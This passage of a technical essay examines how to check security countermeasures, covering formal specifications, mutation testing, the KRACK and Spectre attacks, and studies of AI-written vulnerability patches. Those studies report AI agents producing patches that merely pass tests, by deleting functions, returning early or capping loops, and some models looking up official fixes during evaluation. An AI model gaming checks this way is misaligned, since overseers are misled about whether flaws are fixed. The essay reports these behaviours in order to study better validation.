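A model checker, which explores every state the model can reach, found no such state when the model included only the failures the code was designed to handle. The auditors then added five other problems one at a time, and each led to a violation. Two faults found by other means brought the total to seven gaps. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels the sale while the request to create the charge is still on its way. There is no charge to cancel yet, so it later appears on the terminal, and the customer can pay for a sale that the register shows as cancelled.

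The AI models wrote a patch based on one rule, that the register must leave a note whenever it abandons a charge that might still succeed. Checking the patched formal model with all five problems enabled exposed a remaining defect. If the processor had approved only part of the price, one recovery procedure recorded the payment before the new check could reject it. A second patch fixed this, and the model checker then found no violations. Dubray reports that finding the gaps and verifying the fix took about a day of machine work. He notes that the check didn't cover every requirement. For example, the formal model has no clock, so it can't show that the 180-second time limit works.

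### The automatic refunds

An early draft of the patch had a problem that none of these checks revealed. When the register had to reject a partial payment, the draft automatically refunded the customer. But the register cannot control which employees may issue refunds, so the change would have let all of them do so. The restaurant issues refunds through the processor's website, which has its own login. The models removed the automatic refunds only after Dubray, as the owner, told them about this constraint. He concludes that the formal work could not have found it.

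The model checker did find that the draft's protection against refunding someone twice depended on an untested assumption about the processor. It could find this because the model described refunds. The model didn't describe employees or what they were allowed to do, so no state in it could violate those permissions.

The code did contain a clue, since the register had no refund function. But that could mean either that the owner had forbidden refunds there or that nobody had added them yet, and only the owner knew which.

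Dubray made other decisions of this kind. His audit found three ways a crash at the wrong moment could lose a charge, and he accepted them because his bills are small and staff are present to settle problems in cash. The owner of an unattended ticket machine might decide differently with the same code.

The record service's operators could divide their questions in the same way:

| Question | Where AI could look | What the owner may have to decide |
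|---|---|---|
| Which records exist? | The code and the stored data | Usually nothing |
| What should request 12 return? | The manual and similar errors elsewhere | An error or a substitute, if the sources disagree |
| Who may read record 3? | Existing access checks and contracts | Whether a missing check was deliberate |
| May the service refuse everyone for an hour? | Records of earlier outages | Whose needs come first |

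If Dodds is right that many systems have no coherent specification, some of these questions have no answer, but AI may produce one anyway. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) describes a 2025 seminar where Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary results from a drone-design exercise. AI agents produced well-formed documents but lost track of the context and settled on details too early. He called the results "specifictions" and concluded that generating formal specifications requires human oversight.

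### Faithful descriptions of faulty code

Dubray also measured how accurately seven models could describe his payment system. He recorded 101 steps of the running code, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. Each model read the source code and wrote five specifications in each of three formats: a plain function from one state to the next, the specification language TLA+, and SAM, the programming pattern used in the original code. A step counted as correct only if the specification produced exactly the recorded result.

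| Model | Plain function | TLA+ | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 79.6% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 97.0% | 34.5% | 79.6% |
| Devstral | 92.7% | 65.7% | 58.2% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 87.7% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

Every model scored highest, or tied for highest, with the plain function. Haiku scored zero with SAM because the way it connected its rules kept them from running, although most of the rules were right. The Claude models lost points in TLA+ mostly on steps that the test couldn't score, rather than on wrong answers.

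These results may be better than a team could expect with other code, because the payment code contains an explicit table of its states and transitions. Dubray leaves open how well models would do with code that scatters this information across many functions. He also can't tell whether the Claude models did better because they are more capable or because a Claude model wrote the code.

More importantly, the scores measure how closely a specification matches the code as it was. In some of the runs that supplied the 101 steps, the register accepted $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked it as paid, so a specification could get a perfect score only by reproducing that mistake. Similarly, "return whatever lies at position n" would accurately describe the record service, and the unpatched service meets that specification. The audit found the gaps because it compared the code's behaviour with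 requirements from the code's comments, which described what the developers had wanted.

### Proofs that would hold for any program

A generated specification can also be vacuous, meaning it rules out nothing. The security auditor CertiK describes a case from its work on a program that created a digital coin. The specification required the owner to hold the right to issue more coins once the program had finished successfully, and the proof succeeded. As a test, the auditors changed the program to destroy that right, and the proof still succeeded. It even succeeded when they replaced the requirement with "false", which no program can satisfy.

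The problem came from another team's library. Because of a limitation in the proof tool, the library's specification contained a placeholder that defined every coin's address as 0. The program required the address to be 0x1234, so the tool derived that the program would always stop with an error. Any claim about every successful run is true if there are no successful runs.

The tool had an option to check for such contradictions, which took about a second to run. CertiK now uses this option routinely but warns that it misses some contradictions. Planting a bug is a broader test because it can expose a vacuous specification whatever the cause.

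### Planting bugs to find omissions

A specification that rules out some mistakes may still allow others. The operators of the record service can test their specification with countermeasures they know are wrong. For example, C, D and E all pass a specification that only forbids returning memory from outside the ten records, which shows that it is missing the requirements to serve valid requests and to answer invalid ones with an error.

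*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) automates this test with a tool called FAST, which makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing something, or it may leave a choice open on purpose. To help distinguish these cases, FAST runs the project's ordinary tests on the changed program. If a test fails, the specification is probably missing a requirement that the test's author knew about.

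In the payment network Diem, every account has a counter that should go up by one after each transaction, so that an attacker can't resubmit a transaction. FAST changed the increase to zero. The proof still succeeded, but a test failed, and the developers added the missing requirement.

FAST tried changes at 404 places in Diem's code. Sixteen of the changed programs still passed the proof, and they revealed 13 omissions in the specification. The tests identified eight of these automatically, though four of them only after the developers improved the tests. People had to recognise the other five.

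Amazon's encryption library s2n has 6,772 places to change, too many to try every combination, so FAST borrows a method from fuzzing, which tests programs on large numbers of semi-random inputs. FAST keeps the changed programs that cause fewer proof errors, or new errors, and changes them again. After 72 hours, 348 changed programs had passed the proof. Ji examined 22 and found that 21 revealed omissions in the specification. She had favoured programs that failed tests, so the share among all 348 may be lower.

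Specialists had written both specifications, with far more time than a team has during an attack. A specification that an AI writes mid-attack probably has omissions too. Le-Cong and colleagues tested PatchGuru's assertions by planting bugs in the patched functions. The assertions detected 70% of the bugs, the projects' own tests detected 58%, and the two together detected 81%.

### Authors who make the same mistake

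Tests are useful for judging a specification because someone else usually wrote them. If one AI model writes the countermeasure, the specification and the tests, all three may contain the same misunderstanding.

This happened in the payment system, which the developers tested with an emulator, a program that imitates the payment processor. When the register sends the same charge twice, the processor refuses the second request and identifies the existing charge. The code read that identification from a particular field, and the emulator supplied it there, but the real processor puts it in a link. The register's procedure for recovering from duplicates could therefore never have worked as intended. The audit couldn't detect the mistake because its model relied on the same misunderstanding. A single experiment on the processor's public test server revealed it.

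Asking the same model again may not help. Mistral Large omitted the rule for partial payments in all five of its plain-function specifications, and again in TLA+. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, also made errors in steps that depend on this rule. A second author is more useful if it has different information, such as the manual instead of the code, or access to the real system.

Separate agents may catch some mistakes even when they all use the same model. In a test of EviRepair with the model GLM-5.2, replacing both groups of agents with a single agent lowered the success rate on PatchEval from 73% to 61%. Part of this difference may come from each agent having less to read, rather than from independent judgement.

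### Showing the owner cases to decide

The owner knows things that no AI can read, but may not be able to check a page of TLA+. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* proposes that AI draft several specifications and then let a person choose among them or answer questions in plain English. The proposal doesn't include any results.

Concrete cases seem a good basis for such questions. A tool could find an input for which two draft specifications give different results and ask which result is right. It might have asked Dubray, "The processor approved $16.80 of a $21.80 bill. Should the register refund it?" This would have given him a chance to explain the rule about refunds before anyone wrote the patch. For the record service, A and E differ on request 12, so the tool could ask whether that request should return an error or record 0.

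But people may need more help than an example. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe, Alcino Cunha reported on a large study of students learning a specification language. Students who made a mistake saw counterexamples or other hints, but only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. An owner who knows the business well may do better than a student, but the study is a reason to try such questions before an emergency.

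### Which tests fit within hours

Some of these tests are quick. CertiK's check for contradictions took about a second on a small program, and PatchGuru takes about nine minutes per patch. One experiment on a supplier's test server could also be quick, if the supplier has such a server. EviRepair allows up to three hours for the diagnosis and two for the patch, which may be too slow for a fast-moving attack unless something like C is already in place.

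The number of bugs a team can plant depends on how long each proof takes. Each check of Dubray's original model took under a second, so a team could try thousands of changes to a model of that size. A proof for s2n takes tens of minutes. At 20 minutes per proof, one machine could test 18 changes in six hours, and a 72-hour search like Ji's would take too long. The team would have to choose the changes carefully, starting with the lines that the countermeasure altered and with obvious mistakes such as refusing every request.

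Asking the owner a question takes minutes if the owner is reachable. Dubray was the owner and developer and also wrote the study, so he could answer at once. In a hospital, the person who knows why a rule exists may be asleep or have left years ago.

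## When the attack uses something the specification's model leaves out

A specification can refer only to things in its model of the system, whether an engineer, an owner or an AI model writes it. Dubray could add the refund rule missing from his model because he already knew it. But some attacks use a part of the system that nobody thought belonged in the model, and people disagree about whether a specification written before such an attack could have ruled it out. Two well-documented cases, one in Wi-Fi and one in processors, support different answers.

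### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it first agrees with the access point (usually a router) on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. They already share a secret, often derived from the network's password. Under the WPA2 protocol they exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute the session key from the two numbers and the shared secret.
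3. The access point sends a group key, which every device on the network uses for broadcasts.
4. The laptop confirms and installs both keys, which means that it starts using them. The access point installs the session key when it receives the confirmation.

The laptop encrypts each packet with the session key and a packet number, which it resets whenever it installs a key. A number must never repeat under the same key, because an eavesdropper can use the repetition to decrypt traffic.

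In 2005, researchers published a proof that this handshake was secure. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described an attack on it, known as KRACK, that Vanhoef had found with Frank Piessens. The attacker places himself between the laptop and the access point, passes on the first three messages and blocks the fourth. By then the laptop has installed the key, and it sends packets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The access point has received no confirmation, so it resends message 3, as the standard requires. The attacker forwards it, the laptop installs the same key a second time, and its next packets reuse the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Interference that destroys message 4 can cause the same repetition without an attacker.

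The attacker could then decrypt and replay packets under the most common encryption method, and could also forge them under two others. This version of the attack failed against Windows and iOS because, contrary to the standard, they ignored repeated copies of message 3, but a similar attack on the group key worked against both.

The 2005 proof established that the session key stays private and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and both remained true throughout the attack. But the proof's model left out when a device installs a key. Another proof showed that the encryption method was secure as long as no packet number repeated under the same key. As Vanhoef points out, nobody had combined the two proofs, so nobody had to show that the handshake met this condition.

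### Specifying the Wi-Fi countermeasure

Engineers first tried to fix the problem without a model of it. In October 2015 the developers of wpa_supplicant, a Wi-Fi program common on Linux, patched a bug that made it install an all-zero key when message 3 arrived twice. They were thinking of messages lost to interference, and an attacker could still trigger the bug by inserting a forged message 1 between the two copies of message 3.

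After KRACK became public, the standards body IEEE adopted a countermeasure slightly different from the one KRACK's discoverers had proposed. Both rested on informal arguments, and both failed within about a year. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the official fix and found flaws in patches that companies had shipped. The Register reported in October 2018 that Apple's patches were among those with flaws. The bypass used a power-saving feature. A device receives the group key again when it wakes from sleep, and SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use this to make the device reinstall that key.

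The first proof about the repaired protocol came in August 2020, about three years after the attack. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, modelled repeated messages, sleep mode and packet numbers, with an attacker who controls the whole network. They added a rule that anyone who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and number learns the key. Real attackers usually learn less than this, so the rule is deliberately pessimistic. One of their main requirements was:

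if a device installs a session key K derived from a shared secret M, and nobody reveals M, then the attacker never knows K.

This is close to what the 2005 proof established. KRACK satisfies the requirement in the older model, where the attacker never obtains K, but violates it in the new model, where repeating the number lets the attacker obtain K. Once the model included what the attacker used, the team could detect the attack with almost the same requirement.

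They confirmed that their model exhibits KRACK when the countermeasures are missing. They then proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides if devices follow two rules:

- A device doesn't reset the packet numbers of a key that it is already using.
- A device deletes the group key before going to sleep.

The proof took about twelve person-months to build and has about 70 statements. The prover Tamarin can check most of them automatically, in about two hours. Cremers and colleagues neither found nor ruled out attacks that make a device reinstall the group key and accept old broadcasts again. The second rule is meant to prevent such attacks. They left out side channels and mistakes in individual products, such as Kr00k, which made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected.

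### Instructions that the processor discards

The Spectre attacks became public in January 2018. The simplest version works on code like this:

```
if (y < size)
    x = B[A[y] * 512];
```

The program checks that y is a valid position in the array A, reads the value there, and uses that value to choose a position in a second array, B. If the processor has to wait for size to arrive from memory, it predicts the result of the check and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other branch.

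But discarded instructions still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker who can measure how quickly the machine reads different parts of B can work out which part the program read, and therefore what A[y] contained. This works even when y is past the end of A.

Countermeasure A in the record service begins with the same kind of check. The proof that A never reads outside the ten records covers only instructions that take effect, and it is correct for those. On a real processor, request 12 might still cause part of the key to be fetched and then discarded. If the code used the fetched value to choose another address, as the example does, an attacker running a program on the same machine might recover that part of the key.

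### Speculative non-interference

In December 2018, eleven months after the disclosure, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, published the first precise definition of the leak that a countermeasure has to stop. They assume an attacker who sees which addresses a program reads or writes and which instructions it jumps to, but not the data itself. Let std(σ) be the sequence of these observations when the program starts in state σ on a processor that never guesses, and spec(σ) the sequence on one that does. Write σ ~ σ′ if two starting states agree on all public data. A program satisfies speculative non-interference if

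for all σ and σ′, if σ ~ σ′ and std(σ) = std(σ′), then spec(σ) = spec(σ′).

In other words, if the attacker can't distinguish two secrets by watching ordinary execution, the processor's guesses mustn't let him distinguish them either.

Suppose A has ten entries and starts at address 1000, B starts at address 5000, and the attacker sets y to 12. The secret byte at address 1012 is 3 in one starting state and 7 in the other.

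| Execution | Secret is 3 | Secret is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without guessing | Skip to the end | Skip to the end |
| With a wrong guess | Read 1012, read 6536, discard, skip to the end | Read 1012, read 8584, discard, skip to the end |

The observations match in the first row and differ in the second, so the program violates the definition. If y is 4, ordinary execution makes both reads anyway, so guessing reveals nothing new. For the same reason, the definition doesn't rule out a program that reveals a secret through the addresses it uses in ordinary execution.

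As with regression verification, nobody has to specify what the program is for, but someone does have to say which data is public.

The definition also depends on how the processor predicts branches, which manufacturers often don't disclose. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that it is enough to check one worst case, in which the processor mispredicts every branch. A program that is secure in that case, under their rules for nested branches, is secure for every branch predictor that runs ahead by no more than a chosen number of instructions (they used 200).

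One countermeasure inserts a barrier after the check to make the processor wait for the result, so neither read happens on a wrong guess. Another, speculative load hardening, lets the processor continue but replaces the address of the second read with a fixed one whenever the check fails. The attacker then sees the same two addresses whatever the secret is.

### What Spectector found in the compilers

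The researchers built a tool, Spectector, that explores a program's possible paths and asks an automatic solver whether any two secrets violate the definition. They tested it on 15 variants of the vulnerable code that Paul Kocher had collected, using three compilers with different settings, for a total of 240 compiled programs. Without protection, every variant leaked except one that the compilers' optimisation happened to make safe. With protection, the results depended heavily on the compiler:

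| Compiler and countermeasure | Proved secure without optimisation | Proved secure with optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Visual C++ 19.15, barriers | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Microsoft Visual C++ 19.20, barriers | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Intel ICC, barriers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Clang, barriers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Clang, load hardening | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Intel's compiler and Clang put a barrier after every branch. Microsoft's compiler left several vulnerable branches unprotected, as Kocher had already shown by hand for its older version.

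One of the two failures of load hardening occurred in a program that compares A[y] with a number k and branches on the result. Clang replaced the address of the read with a fixed one but didn't hide the value read from it, so an attacker could learn whether that value equals k. Guarnieri and colleagues doubt that this matters in practice, because on some processors speculative execution may end before the leak occurs, and an operating system can ensure that the fixed address holds no secret.

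The model can also be too narrow. In one optimised program, Intel's compiler inserted a barrier that is unnecessary under the model. But some processors might speculate in a situation the model leaves out, where the barrier might stop a real leak. An engineer who trusted the proof and removed the barrier for speed could make the program vulnerable.

The 2018 model covers only wrong guesses about branches, not guesses about indirect jumps or where a function returns, which other Spectre attacks exploit. The tool also couldn't yet prove anything about the Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, because it treated unsupported instructions as doing nothing and explored only some of the paths. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) presents a newer version of the method, in which a separate component describes the processor's guesses. Its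 guarantee still covers only the kinds of guessing this component describes.

### Which checks would have helped earlier

Checking a general safety property could have exposed KRACK years before anyone found it. Cryptographers already knew that a packet number must not repeat under the same key, and a monitor inside a laptop could have checked this without any information about message 3. Chlipala's method of proving layers together would probably have exposed the flaw too, because a single proof of the handshake and the encryption would have required showing that packet numbers never repeat under the same key, and the attempt would have failed.

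Neither approach would have worked as well against Spectre. The vulnerable program is memory-safe under the ordinary rules of its language. A proof that extends down to the processor's instruction set doesn't help either, because discarded instructions have no effect in that description. The proof would have to include the processor's internal design and a requirement about timing or the cache.

Replaying the attack would have been misleading in both cases. The 2015 repair of wpa_supplicant stopped the repeated message but not the variant with a forged message between the repeats. Both versions of Microsoft's compiler protected Kocher's first example, the basic pattern, so a team that replayed only that example would have approved a countermeasure that left most of the others vulnerable.

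Comparison with the old behaviour wouldn't have helped much. Barriers don't change a program's output, so every Spectre countermeasure would pass, and so would the unchanged program. For Wi-Fi, the comparison could even have flagged a correct patch. Interference sometimes makes an unpatched laptop repeat its packet numbers, so records of normal traffic would include these repeats, and a patch that stopped them could appear to break normal behaviour.

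A requirement to do no harm could have limited how much a countermeasure slowed the machine, but it couldn't have shown whether the leak had stopped. A rollback wouldn't have stopped either attack, but switching away from the weak component would have. People could have used a cable or relied on websites that add their own encryption, and a company worried about Spectre could have stopped sharing machines with strangers. Putting a barrier after every branch is almost as crude as these measures, and it protected all 15 of Kocher's examples before anyone had a definition to check it against.

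An AI model asked to write a specification might have noticed the Wi-Fi flaw by reading the rule about packet numbers alongside the rule about repeated messages, although the standard runs to more than three thousand pages. It would have had less information to help it notice Spectre, because a program's code and manuals don't describe what the processor discards. Guarnieri and colleagues were themselves waiting for better documentation of processors.

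### Whether a model can be wide enough

One response to these cases is to widen the model. Guarnieri and colleagues argue that their processor model can always be extended as people learn more, without changing the definition of security. Pessimistic assumptions can cover some things in advance, as the rule about repeated packet numbers does.

A model can also be used to find attacks that nobody wrote into it. *From Natural Language to Verified Systems* (Nita-Rotaru, 2025) describes an analysis of SCTP, an internet protocol for carrying data between two computers. A flaw disclosed in 2021 let an outsider end other people's connections with a single malformed packet. The computer that received the packet sent an abort message with a valid tag to its real partner, which then closed the connection. Her team's tool, Korg, tries every sequence of messages that a given kind of attacker could send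 and looks for violations of ten requirements. It rediscovered the attack in minutes, then proved that the patch removes it without causing new violations of those requirements. Nita-Rotaru warns that the patch could still allow an attack outside the scope of the analysis, which omits data exchange and lost packets, among other things.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, thinks that widening the model, however far, cannot provide the guarantee people want. A claim that a system is secure covers every attacker and everything about the real machine, so one successful attack refutes it and no number of failed attacks can confirm it. He compares this with Karl Popper's view of scientific theories and Imre Lakatos's view of mathematics, in which counterexamples drive progress.

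His examples include failures at several points. In 2023, researchers discovered that an image editor Google released in 2018 only marked parts of a picture as cropped and kept the data. Nobody had thought to require that cropping delete anything. Another group examined two hardware designs with security proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to exploit every one. Spectre broke the proven confidentiality of the seL4 kernel by using timing, which the kernel's proofs leave out.

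Böhme therefore recommends that a proof be one step in a loop:

1. Prove that the system meets its requirements under stated assumptions.
2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack succeeds, change the requirements, the assumptions or the model until the proof fails for the unpatched system.
4. Patch the system, prove it again and return to step 2.

The third step is useful even to a team that does no other formal work. If the operators of the record service model every response as either a record or an error, request 12 does no harm in the model, so the unpatched service passes and the model can't show that any countermeasure works. Cremers and colleagues applied this test when they removed the Wi-Fi countermeasures and checked that KRACK reappeared, and Nita-Rotaru's team did the same with the original version of SCTP.

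Böhme also considers formally verified systems such as seL4 among the most secure ever built, so the two sides would do much the same work after an attack. They disagree about what a finished proof justifies. The loop in his procedure ends when nobody finds another attack, which depends on how hard people have looked.

Two parts of his case are weaker than the rest. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every interesting question about every program, but the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct. His claim that any sufficiently large system contains exploitable flaws is hard to refute, because if a system has no known flaws, he can reply that nobody has had enough incentive to look for them.

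Evidence could still favour one side. Proponents of wider models would gain support if independently discovered attacks violated requirements in models that already existed. Speculative non-interference allows such a test. It covers every branch predictor within its limit, so a leak through a new predictor should already count as a violation, whereas a leak through a new kind of guess would require another extension. Böhme's position would gain support if attacks on verified systems kept depending on something that each model had left out. It would lose support if attackers stood to gain substantial rewards from breaking a large verified system for years but succeeded only against its unverified parts.

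KRACK and Spectre can't establish how often models fail, because they became famous partly for defeating guarantees that people had trusted. Attacks that an existing model already rules out get much less attention, so well-known cases probably exaggerate the failure rate.

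## How often countermeasures pass the checks and are still wrong

No single check except a full specification of the record service identifies countermeasure A. But a team can run several weaker checks and hope each one catches what the others miss. Whether this makes up for a missing specification depends on how many wrong countermeasures pass every check.

The table shows how often countermeasures for the record service pass the checks and are still wrong. Its last row covers a later attack, in which someone requests record 3, which belongs to another client.

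| Check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 12 no longer returns the key | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No request reads memory outside the ten records | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Requests 0 to 9 get the same records as before | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Every other request gets an error | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Nobody but its owner gets record 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

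Only A and E are memory-safe and keep the answers for 0 to 9 unchanged. To separate them, someone has to state what an out-of-range request should get, as in the fourth row.

Even then, A returns record 3 to anyone who requests it. Only C stops the later attack, and it does so by blocking the owner too. A repair that checked ownership could even fail the third row if the team sent its test requests from an account that owns none of the records.

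### Checks that miss the same mistakes

Let p be the share of proposed countermeasures that are right, and suppose each check detects a share d of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. If n checks miss mistakes independently of one another, the share of wrong countermeasures among those that pass all n is

(1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ].

Suppose half of 100 countermeasures are right, and each check detects 60% of the wrong ones. One check leaves 20 wrong countermeasures alongside the 50 right ones, so 29% of those that pass are wrong. Three independent checks leave about 3 wrong ones, or 6% of those that pass. But if all three checks miss the same 20, the share stays at 29%, and adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't lower it.

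Real checks presumably fall somewhere between these cases. To find out where, someone has to use other methods to examine countermeasures that passed.

### What reviewers rejected after the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the August 2025 final, which ran for about 143 hours. The organisers wrote most of the final's 63 flaws, modelling them on past bugs, so that AI models couldn't have memorised the repairs.

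In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's results and ran two reference agents on the same flaws. The agents were MultiRetrieval, a simple loop that searches the code and writes a patch, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both received a working attack and the crash report, and could write up to three patches in each of three runs. A patch had to build, stop the attack and pass functional tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed, which took about a week of work per agent.

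The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). They found five kinds of error:

- **Wrong cause.** When a program looped forever, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of repairing the loop.
- **Incomplete repair.** The networking library Mongoose also exists as one large file that combines its separate source files. The crash reports named the separate files, so agents patched those and missed the combined file that the compiler was using.
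- **Changed behaviour.** One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours at the edges. Another was meant to check where the links in an archive led, but it rewrote relative links as absolute ones.
- **New faults.** One patch removed a call that released memory, which caused a leak. Another made part of an encoding routine unreachable.
- **Missing knowledge of the subject.** In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, patches confused the length that a packet claims to have with the length that the program has verified.

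The missing test can require specialised knowledge. To catch the mistake in the image patch, for example, a tester would have had to know that the colour conversion uses neighbouring pixels.

MultiRetrieval used an AI model from February 2025, chosen because its training ended before the challenges existed, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. But the flaws that these two agents repaired correctly were mostly textbook cases, in which the crash report pointed to the cause and the nearby code was enough to work out a repair, and this may not be true of a new threat.

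### What the more accurate finalists did

Some finalists' patches were wrong less often, about 16% of the time for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta wrote each patch against one attack but tested it on several before submitting it, and had an AI model judge whether the patch addressed the root cause. Trail of Bits used several attacks throughout, and a separate agent studied failed attempts and suggested corrections. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and the judges rejected none of its patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's result partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws the team happened to patch.

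They conclude that the accurate systems each tested on several attacks, fuzzed the patched program or had an AI model review the patch. This is weak evidence that those practices made the systems more accurate. The team Fuzzing Brain also tested on several attacks and fuzzed its patched programs, yet only 23% of its patches were right, largely because it submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The teams also patched different flaws. Teams had little reason to filter their patches more strictly, because the penalty for mistakes was small. A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points on a challenge.

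A rough calculation gives a similar figure. DeepDiff detected 64% of wrong patches and flagged 18% of right ones in a test with planted errors. If comparison with the old program had the same rates on agents' own mistakes, discarding the flagged patches would cut Claude Code's 53 to about 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 21% of the remaining patches would still be wrong.

How a team chooses among passing patches also affects whether it ends up with a correct one. In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) describe the system that repaired the most flaws in the final. They noticed that some of their agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early from it, which pass when a project has few tests. Their system submits the first patch that passes, so they ran the more reliable agents first. If all the agents had started together, the system would often have submitted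 the fast, bad patches. A team in a hurry faces the same problem when it installs whatever passes first, because a patch that refuses every request takes less time to write than a proper repair.

### Six difficult flaws and an unreliable grader

The password-manager company 1Password tested harder flaws. Its researchers chose six that had recently become public and took changes in several places to fix. One was Copy Fail, which let ordinary Linux users gain full control of a machine. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches under varying conditions, and excluded 400 attempts in which the model had looked for the official fix.

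1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), in the version updated in October 2026, gives these results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

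The changes in the middle row included rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones, as countermeasure D does. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, attackers could get their own text evaluated as a program. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead of using a restricted evaluator, which was the proper repair. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page gives the share of robust fixes as 17%, apparently by excluding the fragile ones from the 26.0%.

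These percentages aren't comparable with the 38% and 46% from the AI Cyber Challenge, which were shares of patches that had passed a series of checks. The researchers at 1Password graded every patch, including ones that no test had approved.

The researchers also varied the guidance they gave the models. With vetted, correct guidance about the flaw and its repair, 31% of patches were clean fixes, about twice the 15% with wrong guidance. Accounts of the August version give 65% for correct guidance, which suggested that understanding the flaw was most of the difficulty in fixing it. The revised figure of 31% means that more than two-thirds of patches were not clean fixes even when the models had correct guidance.

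The study's most useful evidence about checks may be the failure of its own grading. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), a hostile commentary by Davi Ottenheimer, draws on the later pages of the August paper by Mierczuk and colleagues. According to Ottenheimer, the paper reports that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The graders used the official fix as the correct answer. For Copy Fail, that fix contained an off-by-one error, which the Linux developers corrected in the next change, but the graders had only the faulty version. Of the Copy Fail patches, 248 contained the same error, and the graders detected it in 24. A plain comparison with the corrected code found all 248.

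An AI reviewer given a reference answer missed 90% of the patches with one particular bug, because the reference had the same bug. Adding a second reviewer with the same reference would hardly have helped, since both would tend to miss the same mistakes.

The overall shares didn't change in the October update, so they presumably rest on the same grades, and the true share of clean fixes could differ noticeably from 26%. Ottenheimer's account suggests it is lower, since for the Chrome flaw the graders also passed many patches that only moved the problem elsewhere. Other critics think the study was unfair to the models. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects to arithmetic errors and ignored prior work, and cites a post in which Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. 1Password now concedes that its constraints may have limited what the tools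 could produce.

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out newer models, but one model generation may not change much. On *PatchEval* (2025), the collection Shi and colleagues used for EviRepair, the agent Codex passed 187 of 230 tasks with GPT-5.5 and 193 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests that developers add with the fix

Developers often add tests when they repair a flaw. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that these tests contain information a captured attack doesn't, such as where the root cause lies. The tests can therefore expose incorrect patches that pass every check available before the repair.

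A group at Northwestern University measured how many. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They judged each AI-written patch in four steps:

1. The patched program has to build.
2. The attack, repeated ten times, must never cause the crash.
3. The project's existing tests have to pass.
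4. The tests that the developers added with their own fix have to pass too.

One bug was in PHP's range() function, which produces a list of values and could crash when its two arguments were of different types. The developers fixed how it recognises types. An alternative patch raises an error just before the point of the crash if either argument isn't text. Both patches pass the first three steps, but the alternative rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text '0' to a number. Only the developers' new test checks this.

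With the same agent and instructions, three generations of Claude models gave these results:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the old tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the new tests. The old tests could have caught at most six of the 33, because only six of the model's 112 patches failed them. Even if they caught all six, 27 of the remaining 95 patches were still wrong by the developers' standard. Adding the old tests to attack replay therefore lowered the share of passing patches that were wrong from 33% to 28% at best.

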